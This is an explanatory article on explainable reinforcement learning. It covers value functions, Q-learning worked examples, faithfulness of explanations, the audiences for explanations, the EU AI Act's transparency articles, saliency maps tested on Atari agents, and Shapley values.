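# Explainable reinforcement learning: what it is for and how it differs from inner alignment

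## How reinforcement learning agents decide, and why their decisions are hard to explain

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making the decisions of agents trained by reinforcement learning understandable to people. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that gets a higher total score. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Atari games and Go, grasp objects with a robot arm and control traffic signals. XRL often comes up alongside inner alignment, which is agreement between the goal an agent has learned and the objective its designers trained it on. A good explanation might expose a wrongly learned goal, but whether people can understand an agent does not depend on whether its goal is right.

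### The basic vocabulary

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent is in some state, a description of its situation such as a position on a board. It takes an action, the environment moves it to a new state, and it receives a single number called a reward. Training pushes the agent to accumulate reward. Designers usually write the reward function, which determines the reward at each step, by hand.

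A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may specify one action per state or, as Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give each action a probability.

The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less. Designers pick a discount factor, written γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, and multiply a reward by γ once for every step of delay. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

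G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state, V(s), is the return, or total discounted reward, that the agent can expect if it follows its policy from state s. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. "Expected" means averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. These quantities are useful because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they turn delayed consequences into predictions that an agent can learn. An agent with accurate Q-values takes the action with the largest Q-value and doesn't need to look ahead.

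### A row of five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 2 and can move one cell left or right at each step. Moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Reaching the coin in cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent moves right first and keeps going, it reaches the coin on its third move. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. If it moves left first, it lands in cell 1 and then needs four moves to the right. The coin comes on the fifth move and the return is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The same arithmetic fills in the other cells, for an agent that heads right after its first move:

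| Cell | Q-value of moving left | Q-value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6561 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.6561 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

Nobody gives the agent this table. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent starts with a guess for every entry, say 0, and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far each correction goes. With α set to 1 for simplicity, suppose the agent happens to walk straight to the coin three times. The first walk changes only the entry for moving right in cell 4, which goes from 0 to 1. On the second walk, the entry for moving right in cell 3 becomes 0.9, and on the third, the entry for moving right in cell 2 becomes 0.81. The coin's value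 spreads backwards one cell per walk. The entry for moving left in cell 2 is still 0 because the agent has never tried that move.

If someone asks why the trained agent moved right, "because 0.81 exceeds 0.6561" is a true answer, and it is exactly the comparison the program made. But it is almost useless, because it mentions neither the coin nor the distance to it. A more useful answer is that the coin is three moves to the right, going left first would delay reaching it by two moves, and each move of delay reduces its value by a tenth. With a discount factor of 1, both first moves would be worth exactly 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The choice of right over left therefore depends entirely on a setting the designers picked, which nobody could tell from the two numbers alone.

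The value 0.81 also doesn't determine which rewards the agent expects, or when. A certain coin worth 1 on the third move gives 0.81, and so does an immediate reward of 0.81, or an even chance of a coin worth 2 on the third move. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These values are close, but flying up gives nothing until a single large reward on the fifth step, while flying down gives a small reward on every step from the second. The individual rewards cannot be recovered from the Q-value because it is only their expected discounted sum.

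Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove a related result about future states. In their example, the first move leads to one of two states, and the best continuation from either gives a total reward of 2. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent takes, so one cannot infer the route from the value alone. Somebody who can run the agent can watch where it goes, but Yau and colleagues point out that a new run may differ from the future that the Q-values encode, for instance because the environment has changed since training.

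### What a neural network adds

The table for the row needs only eight numbers, but an agent that plays an Atari game from raw pixels would need an entry for every possible screen, more than any table could hold. Designers therefore replace the table with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training gradually adjusts the multipliers in these steps, which are called parameters. The network takes the screen as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Combining reinforcement learning with neural networks in this way is called deep reinforcement learning. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that these networks usually have thousands, if not millions, of parameters.

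Each number in the table belongs to a particular move in a particular cell, and anyone can check it by counting steps. A parameter in a network, however, helps compute the values of a great many states, and nothing marks it as having to do with coins or walls. A person can still give the unhelpful answer that "this action scored higher", but can no longer inspect how the score came about.

Even that explanation is not available for some agents. Towers and colleagues distinguish algorithms that act directly on their Q-values from those that use a value estimate only as a critic during training. In the second kind, the network outputs action probabilities, and the value estimate helps shape those probabilities but does not pick the action. When such an agent misbehaves, the fault may also lie outside the network. Heuillet and colleagues list the design of the reward function, the encoding of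 the observations and the training algorithm as other possible sources.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

Most techniques for explaining neural networks were first developed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled with the right answer, which is called supervised learning. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, stress how much classifiers and reinforcement learning agents share. In both, a neural network turns many features into one result, and the network is what makes that result hard to explain. A technique that highlights the pixels behind the label "cat" will therefore also highlight the pixels behind the action "left". This is useful, but in the five-cell row it would highlight the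 agent and the coin without explaining why left was the worse move.

An agent's decisions are hard to explain partly because rewards arrive late. A chess program may get its only reward at the end of the game, dozens of moves after the one that decided it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the resulting problem of credit assignment, or working out which actions were responsible for the outcome. This problem arises in training and again when someone tries to explain the agent, because the reason for an action may lie far from the moment the agent took it.

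Gajcin and Dusparic give an example in which an agent must pick up a key of any colour and carry it to the lock of the same colour, across a grid where some squares are ice. Stepping on ice carries a small chance of a large penalty. If someone asks why the agent moved right, one could answer that it had earlier picked up the blue key, that the blue lock is in that direction, or that it puts speed above safety and the short route crosses the ice. All three answers can be correct at once, and none describes the square the agent is standing on. In the standard mathematics, the state must contain everything that bears on what happens next, so "holding the blue key" is part of the present state. This describes the policy correctly, but the person asking may also want to know how the agent came to hold that key.

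An agent's actions also change its later inputs, and so the data it learns from. A classifier's verdict on one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, and much of statistical theory assumes data of this kind, with each example drawn independently of the others. In the row of cells, an agent that happened to walk right from the beginning has a 0 where the table above has 0.6561, because it never went left. It makes the same choice in cell 2 as a fully trained agent, but with much weaker grounds for it. An explanation that compares the two moves would use a value for going left that the agent never learned. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, name delayed rewards, credit assignment and this dependence in the data as the reasons why so few papers on explanation had dealt with reinforcement learning.

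Finally, reinforcement learning has no labelled correct action. When a classifier calls a cat a dog, anyone can see the error by comparing the output with the label. The reward scores what the agent did but doesn't show what it should have done instead. Several actions may be equally good, as in the example with two routes worth 2, and the agent's choice between them may have no explanation beyond chance in training. The lack of labels is also a practical problem. Gajcin and Dusparic note that explanation techniques that draw on a classifier's training set need reworking, because an agent has no natural equivalent of one.

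### Explanation, faithfulness and transparency

An explanation is anything offered to a person to answer why an agent behaves as it does, such as a sentence, a highlighted image, a set of rules or a video clip. Whether it works depends on who receives it. Krajna and colleagues give the example of explaining the lung problems of a man who lives near a waste incinerator. A person who knows where he lives may need to hear how airborne particles damage lungs, while a person who already knows about the particles needs only his address.

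An explanation's target is what it explains. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. An explanation can also target the agent's goal, which is the target that matters most for inner alignment.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision. The standard account comes from research on language processing but does not depend on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the program reached it. Such an explanation may be worse than none, because the judge will rely on it. An explanation can also be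 useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights are unrelated to how the system works.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. One common measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which a simple stand-in model makes the same decision as the original. The rule "always move right" has perfect fidelity to the trained agent in the row, although the agent compares Q-values and contains no such rule. Matching decisions are evidence of a shared process only if we assume that models that decide alike also reason alike. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more demanding criterion, that a faithful explanation should help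 an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The result then depends heavily on which inputs are used, since "it goes right" and "it goes to the coin" predict equally well from every cell of the row, and their predictions differ only if somebody moves the coin. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the question of whether an explanation is faithful with how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

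A post-hoc explanation is made after training for a policy that a person cannot read. An interpretable policy is one that a person can read directly, such as a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) observes that a person can take in a small tree whole, but can only follow single decisions from top to bottom in a large, fairly shallow one. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test like any other. They cite the attention weights of language models, which researchers had taken for a direct view of the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on them. A policy can also be perfectly readable without giving a reason, as with "always move right", which fully describes what the agent will do in the row but does not refer to the coin.

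Transparency means that people who use, oversee or are affected by an agent can learn how it decides. Heuillet and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a model's capacity to be understandable by itself. An interpretable policy that its owner keeps secret is not transparent to outsiders in the wider sense.

Researchers define "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably. Others call models "interpretable" if they are readable by design and "explainable" if they need a post-hoc account. Krajna and colleagues define explainability as understanding how inputs lead to outputs, and interpretability as being able to say what happens inside the model. Saulières acknowledges using "explanation" broadly, for both readable agents and accounts made afterwards. Below, "explainable reinforcement learning" also covers both, while "interpretable" describes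 only a policy whose own form a person can read.

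## What explainable reinforcement learning is for

People wanted automated systems to explain their decisions long before those systems used neural networks. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a medical program that applied hand-written rules, justified its advice by printing a trace of its steps. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a trace is of little use when a program plans many uncertain steps ahead, because the computation is too complex to show directly. Their alternative could prove that a recommendation was right, which later explanations of neural networks can rarely do.

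### From course advice to neural networks

Khan and colleagues worked on planning, in which the computer is given every transition probability and reward and calculates the best policy without trial and error. One of their programs advised undergraduates at the University of Waterloo on which two electives to take next. Students had to pass six electives in three terms, covering at least three areas. The transition probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates.

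Because the program has all the probabilities, it can write the value of its recommended action as a sum:

V = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + …

Here r is the reward for a particular outcome, such as completing a degree requirement, and λ (lambda) is the expected number of times the policy reaches that outcome, with later visits counting for less. The program ranks the terms by importance and adds them to the explanation one at a time until they are enough to prove that every other action has a lower value. This test assumes that every omitted outcome brings the lowest possible reward, so an omitted penalty cannot overturn the result. Khan and colleagues call this a minimal sufficient explanation.

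In the five-cell row from the previous section, with the agent in cell 2, the sum needs only one term because the coin is worth 1 and every other move is worth 0. Moving right has a λ of 0.81 for collecting the coin, so its sum is 0.81, compared with 0.6561 for moving left. The program would fill in a ready-made sentence stating that moving right is likely to take the agent to the coin about 0.81 times. This improves on a bare comparison of Q-values because it mentions the coin. But the agent is certain to reach the coin, so the number looks odd unless the user knows that it includes the discount. The sentence would also describe 0.81 as "as high as any other action", because the program uses "higher" only for a figure twice that of the next-best action.

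In the course program, explanations needed only one or two of four possible terms in all 182 starting situations that Khan and colleagues tried. In a second program, which prompted people with dementia through washing their hands, explanations needed two to six of 19 terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. Thirty-seven students then judged three of the course explanations each. They understood the explanation without further information in 59% of these judgments and found that it helped with the decision in 71%. Still, 24 of the 37 found explanations by human advisers easier to understand.

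Hayes and Shah (2017) applied the idea to robots in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. Their system writes descriptions of a robot's policy and answers questions from people who work with the robot. It handles hand-written controllers and agents that learn a table of values or use deep reinforcement learning. One of its aims is to let non-experts find faults.

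With deep reinforcement learning, however, the proof usually can't be obtained. An agent that learns by trial and error has no list of transition probabilities, so nobody can calculate exactly how often its policy will reach each outcome. In a survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) trace the field's recent growth to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The programme began with classifiers and similar systems and later included reinforcement learning. Milani and colleagues chose 49 papers to represent the field. Saulières's survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, covers more than 250, gathered from twelve earlier surveys and a keyword search, with a cutoff of 2024.

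### Who wants an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide the uses of explanations into debugging and teaming. Debugging covers developers' checks before an agent is released and investigations after a failure. Teaming covers the agent's work with people who supervise it, get help from it or share a task with it.

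They illustrate both with a small game in which an agent controls a soldier who should protect farmers from skeletons. A developer may want to know whether the soldier went north to save a farmer or only to kill a skeleton. A person playing a farmer has a more immediate need to know what the soldier will do. If she learns that it is about to cross the bridge to meet a skeleton, she can move closer and keep farming while the soldier protects her.

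Developers need explanations because one symptom can have several causes. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, list faults that they plan to plant in agents. One of these agents searches a grid for treasures worth 10 or 1. Suppose it can reach a small treasure on its first move and a large one on its fifth. With a discount factor of 0.99, the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6, so the agent goes for it. If somebody has set the discount factor to 0.3 by mistake, the large treasure is worth only 10 × 0.3⁴, or 0.081, and the agent takes the small one. It also takes the small one if the training code caps every reward at 1, a common technique, because the large treasure is then worth 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. A recording of the agent would look the same in both cases, but the developer would need to change the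 discount factor in the first case and the rewards in the second.

Debugging is probably the most common use of explainable reinforcement learning in practice. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of deployed explanation systems, not limited to reinforcement learning, in which the main users were engineers debugging a model. They propose scoring explanation methods by giving a broken agent to a coding program built on a language model, letting the program use one method to repair the agent, and measuring how well the repaired agent performs. They have published the design but no results so far.

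End users have to decide when to rely on an agent. In the handwashing program, the explanation was meant for the caregiver, who had to judge whether a prompt made sense, rather than for the person washing their hands. The caregiver needs to know the program's goal and what it doesn't take into account, but has no use for the discount factor. Gyevnar and Towers argue more generally that an explanation made for debugging will not help end users decide how far to trust an agent.

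People who work alongside an agent need to know what it will do next. Gyevnar and Towers suggest judging explanations for these people by the team's score, how long the team takes and how often its members get in each other's way. In their game, the soldier and the farmer might stay side by side, which keeps the farmer safe but leaves the field untended.

Regulators and accident investigators want to know who is responsible for a failure. Rachum and colleagues plan to test an agent that cools a data centre where the temperature sensor reads 5°C too high. The agent would cool too much, and a faithful explanation would be that it was responding to a high temperature reading. That would shift the inquiry from the agent's training to whoever maintains the sensor. Highlighting the temperature input would not be enough by itself, since the investigator would also need to know the true temperature.

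Scientists may care less about the agent than about what its strategy reveals. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and a scientist who studies a strategy usually wants to use the first to reach the second. The advisers at Waterloo did this on a small scale when they saw the program's probabilities as a way to check their own impressions of which courses were hard. Such conclusions are only as reliable as the model, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of a bad chess program doesn't show how to play chess well.

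Different audiences can make conflicting demands on an explanation of the same recommendation. Khan and colleagues note that a designer who is debugging wants an explanation complete enough to prove that the recommended action is best, while a user wants to read as little as possible. Their method tries to satisfy both, and they suggest relaxing the completeness or brevity requirement to suit the audience.

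### What researchers have chosen to explain

The research literature is easier to sort by what is being explained than by audience. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, March 2026) pooled the categories of three surveys: Vouros (2022), Milani and colleagues (2024), and a 2025 version of Saulières's survey.

| Explanation target | Typical question | Papers | Surveys with a matching category |
|---|---|---|---|
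| Policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 | All three |
| Single action | Why did it do that just then? | 105 | All three |
| Learning | How did training lead to this policy? | 17 | Milani and colleagues |
| Trajectory (one run of states and actions) | Which moments decided the outcome? | 11 | Saulières |
| Objective | What is the agent trying to achieve? | 3 | Vouros |

Policies and single actions make up about 90% of the total. Saulières attributes the small amount of work on sequences to the influence of research on classifiers, where the only things to explain are single decisions and the whole model.

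The figure of 3 for objectives is strikingly low, given how much a wrongly learned goal matters, but it exaggerates the neglect because only Vouros had a category for objectives. The other surveys put papers on goals under other headings. For example, Rachum and colleagues present reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into parts for different kinds of reward, as a way of explaining a single action, although it also shows what the agent is trading off. The three surveys are also not independent, since Saulières drew on both of the others. The published version of Saulières's survey has 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and 13 on sequences. These numbers are so close to the pooled ones that the pooled proportions probably depend a good deal on how one reviewer sorted the field.

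### The argument from transparency

Apart from debugging and scientific study, most reasons for wanting explanations depend on an argument with three premises:

1. People who rely on an agent, or answer for what it does, need its reasons.
2. The explanation gives the reasons that in fact produced the decision.
3. Once people have those reasons, they can contest the decision, correct the agent or decline to use it.

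Each premise has drawn objections, mostly in debates about classifiers used in medicine, credit and criminal justice.

One objection is that people need an agent to be safe, accurate and fair, not to give reasons, and that they can check for these properties directly. An auditor can compare how a system treats different groups to find out whether it discriminates, and an engineer can test whether it is safe. Because "interpretable" and "black box" have no settled meaning, demanding interpretability may only distract from the real aims. In medicine, this reasoning leads to reliabilism, the view that a good enough record justifies relying on a system that nobody can explain.

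However, a track record covers only conditions like those in which it was compiled. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, a classifier can learn to call anything orange a basketball and still do well on new photographs from the same collection. Rachum and colleagues plan to include a cooling agent that trains on summer weather and then runs in winter. Its code has no fault, and its summer record would look good. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a middle position on medical systems, treating opacity as a problem where it threatens to keep a model from working beyond the cases it learned from, or where it makes doctor and machine decide worse together. Applied to agents, this gives a narrower premise that is easier to defend. An agent's reasons matter when it meets unfamiliar conditions or when a person has to combine its judgment with their own.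 The owner of a chess program who only wants it to win can do without its reasons.

The premise that explanations give the real reasons for a decision is weakest for post-hoc explanations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that developers should use interpretable models for such decisions and that work on explaining black boxes perpetuates serious misconceptions. For example, a stand-in model that matches the original in nine cases out of ten gives a wrong account of the tenth, while one that matched in every case could replace the original. Milani and colleagues add that a stand-in trained on examples of an agent's behaviour may fail in situations that those examples do not include. They also warn that plausible accounts composed after the fact can make people trust an agent for reasons unconnected to how it decides. Images that highlight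 the important parts of a screen have also failed some experimental tests.

An obvious remedy is to train a readable policy from the start, and researchers have often tried this. In Saulières's survey, 54 works learn a policy in an understandable form and 34 build a readable approximation of an opaque one. However, 20 of the 54 are about policies that split a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 focus on making the policy interpretable. Even a readable policy, such as the rule "always move right", may not include a reason for its actions.

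A simplified explanation can still be true. The explanations by Khan and colleagues leave out most of the calculation, but what remains is true and proves that the recommendation is best under the program's own model. The objection to stand-ins applies only when an explanation substitutes a different calculation, not when it leaves out terms from the original. For a deep network, however, usually nobody can show that the omitted part makes no difference without the transition probabilities.

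Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, expects that explanation may never catch up with the growing complexity of models. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect. That seems right for a developer looking for a hypothesis to test, since the test will expose a wrong one. But a false explanation does not help somebody who wants to contest a decision, because she would be arguing against a reason that played no part in it.

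The last premise, that reasons give people some control, has modest support from the Waterloo study. In 26 of the 111 judgments, the student initially disagreed with the recommendation, and in 9 of those the student accepted it after reading the explanation. In most of the others, the choice depended on something the program did not model, such as the student's interests or career plans, so no explanation could have changed it. Because the explanations mentioned only degree requirements, these students had good grounds to decline the advice. The study does not show whether the students who changed their minds chose better courses.

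Correcting an agent is harder than declining its advice. Milani and colleagues discuss a method that identifies the training experiences that most influenced a decision, but observe that it does not show how to change the training to remove unwanted behaviour. Contesting a decision requires someone with the authority to reverse it, and an explanation cannot provide that authority. As Gyevnar and Towers note, agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so nobody can review the reasons for each one. Explanations can also make people more confident without making them better at judging the agent.

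Few researchers have tested whether explanations give people this control. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within XRL, only 55 included a user study. According to Gyevnar and Towers, studies with human participants commonly ask how well they understand an explanation or how much they like it. Gyevnar and Towers would rather test whether people can use the explanation to do things like predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list or name a change in the situation that would make it act differently. They acknowledge that such tests rule out some explanations that would be useful in practice, because the explanation must not contain the answer. They also call for measuring an explanation's "actionability", its power to affect what people do. Actionability alone is too weak a standard, since a persuasive falsehood also changes what people do. Researchers also need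 to check that people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

### What European law requires

The European Union has written parts of this argument into its AI Act. The Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in road traffic. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's features that help explain its output.

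Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the organisation must explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

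Neither article requires a readable policy or sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful. An organisation could arguably satisfy Article 86 by describing how it weighed the system's output against other evidence, without explaining what happened inside the network. An agent that controls traffic signals as a safety component would come under Article 13, but a driver harmed by its decisions could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation, because Article 86 excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. Neither article would cover an agent that only plays Atari games.

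The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and education, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. People probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027 because, although it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, it covers only systems that count as high-risk under the postponed rules.

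## Explanations of a single action

Someone who asks why an agent acted as it did usually has an alternative in mind. Rachum and colleagues illustrate this with a burning barn. It is true that the barn burned because it had oxygen in it, but that doesn't help an owner who wants to know why this barn caught fire when the neighbouring buildings did not. A lit cigarette in the hay is a better answer because only this barn had one. Researchers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil.

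Methods for explaining a single action differ mainly in what they compare. Saliency maps, Shapley values and counterfactual states compare the agent's situation with one in which part of the input is missing or different. Causal explanations and reward decomposition compare the agent's action with another it could have taken in the same situation.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Early maps for reinforcement learning used calculus to find how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. These maps were hard to read, because the small changes with the largest effect on a network often make no visual sense. Another method covers part of the image with a grey square, but the square adds something new and might, for example, make a classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant.

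Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region instead. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without adding a new object. For each point they test, they compute

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is largest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The new frame I′ is therefore blurred near the point and almost unchanged elsewhere. The network processes both frames, and the saliency of the point is

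S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of scores that the network gives the actions before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the scores for left and right are 2 and 1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1 and 1.5. The saliency is then ½ × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction and colour the frame according to the results. A second map shows how much the same blurs change the network's estimate of the state's value.

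The map doesn't show which action a region leads the agent to favour, because the formula squares the changes and adds them up. In the example, blurring the ball makes left less attractive and right more attractive, but the opposite changes would give the same 0.625.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) makes the saliency map specific to the action the agent chose. In one of its chess positions, White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen, which works because a knight protects the bishop. To test a piece's importance, the method removes it from the board and recalculates the Q-values. Removing White's queen lowers the Q-value of every move, so an earlier method that measures only the fall in the chosen move's Q-value marks White's queen as important, although she plays no part in the trap. Removing one of Black's pawns makes a different bishop move better, so a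 map that compares whole policies marks the pawn as important.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values into relative preferences:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over all legal moves b. Δp is the amount by which removing the piece lowers P for the chosen move. If every move gets worse by the same amount, Δp is 0. SARFA also measures how much the removal changes the relative preferences among the other moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It converts D into a similarity K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if those preferences stay the same. The saliency is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

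As an illustration, suppose there are three legal moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and the agent plays the first.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.26 |

SARFA correctly ignores the queen and gives the knight the highest score. The pawn's score is lower but not 0, because improving any rival move reduces the relative preference for the chosen one. Puri and colleagues consider such a pawn irrelevant. That is reasonable when explaining why the bishop move works, but the pawn is a good explanation of why the agent didn't prefer the other bishop move.

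SARFA changes only the scoring. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) points out that it does not prescribe how to alter the input, so users still have to choose whether to blur, cover or remove parts of it. Chess players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with the older ones, but still had to work out how the highlighted pieces related to each other.

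### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Saliency maps of these agents can highlight the tunnel, but this doesn't by itself show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

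They then tested three claims of their own using ToyBox, a version of some Atari games in which experimenters can set the position of every object. This let them change the game itself instead of blurring pixels. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made three kinds of saliency map, including the blur-based kind.

In Breakout, researchers moved the whole wall sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the tunnel should have had similar saliency in its new position. Instead, its saliency decreased when the wall moved left and increased when the wall moved right. It also changed when the researchers reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together.

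In Amidar, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by freezing the score, making it count down, setting it to random numbers or repeatedly resetting it to 0. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency followed almost the same pattern as before. Changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27).

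Atrey and colleagues had also noticed that enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, distance had almost no effect on salience, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it without other evidence.

These results weaken the claims more than they weaken the maps. The Breakout agent may have learned to aim at tunnels only where it usually digs them, in which case the map should have changed. In Amidar, interfering with the score harmed the agent's play, so the map correctly highlighted something the agent depended on, but it could not show how the agent used it. Atrey and colleagues also object to the maps because blurring creates images that the game would never produce, so the network's response to them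 may not mean much.

The best evidence in favour of the maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues knew what the maps should reveal. They added pixels to the top of each frame that showed which action an expert agent would probably take, and trained networks to copy the expert. For a control group, the pixels were random. Both groups played at or above human level and looked the same in action, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested. The maps can therefore reveal when an agent relies on a cue it shouldn't be using. The test was easy, though, because the cue stayed in one place and directly indicated the action, and the networks learned by imitation rather than from reward.

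*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) also provides some support for blur-based maps. It examines an agent with a built-in mask that controls which parts of the image the rest of the network receives, and the maps matched this mask well. Defenders can therefore still claim that the maps often show where an agent gets its information.

Saliency maps can also suggest what to investigate. Greydanus and colleagues found that some partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts they were supposed to avoid. So they checked the reward function and found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of 0 instead of a penalty.

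### Shapley values

Altering one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. If two road signs both point to the airport, hiding either one makes no difference, but hiding both would. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination of features. Suppose v(C) is the outcome when only the features in set C are known. One adds the features in some order, records how much each changes the outcome, and averages the results over all possible orders. For feature i out of n, this gives

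φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. The first factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. If finding the airport is worth 1 and either sign is enough, whichever sign comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each sign therefore gets a Shapley value of ½.

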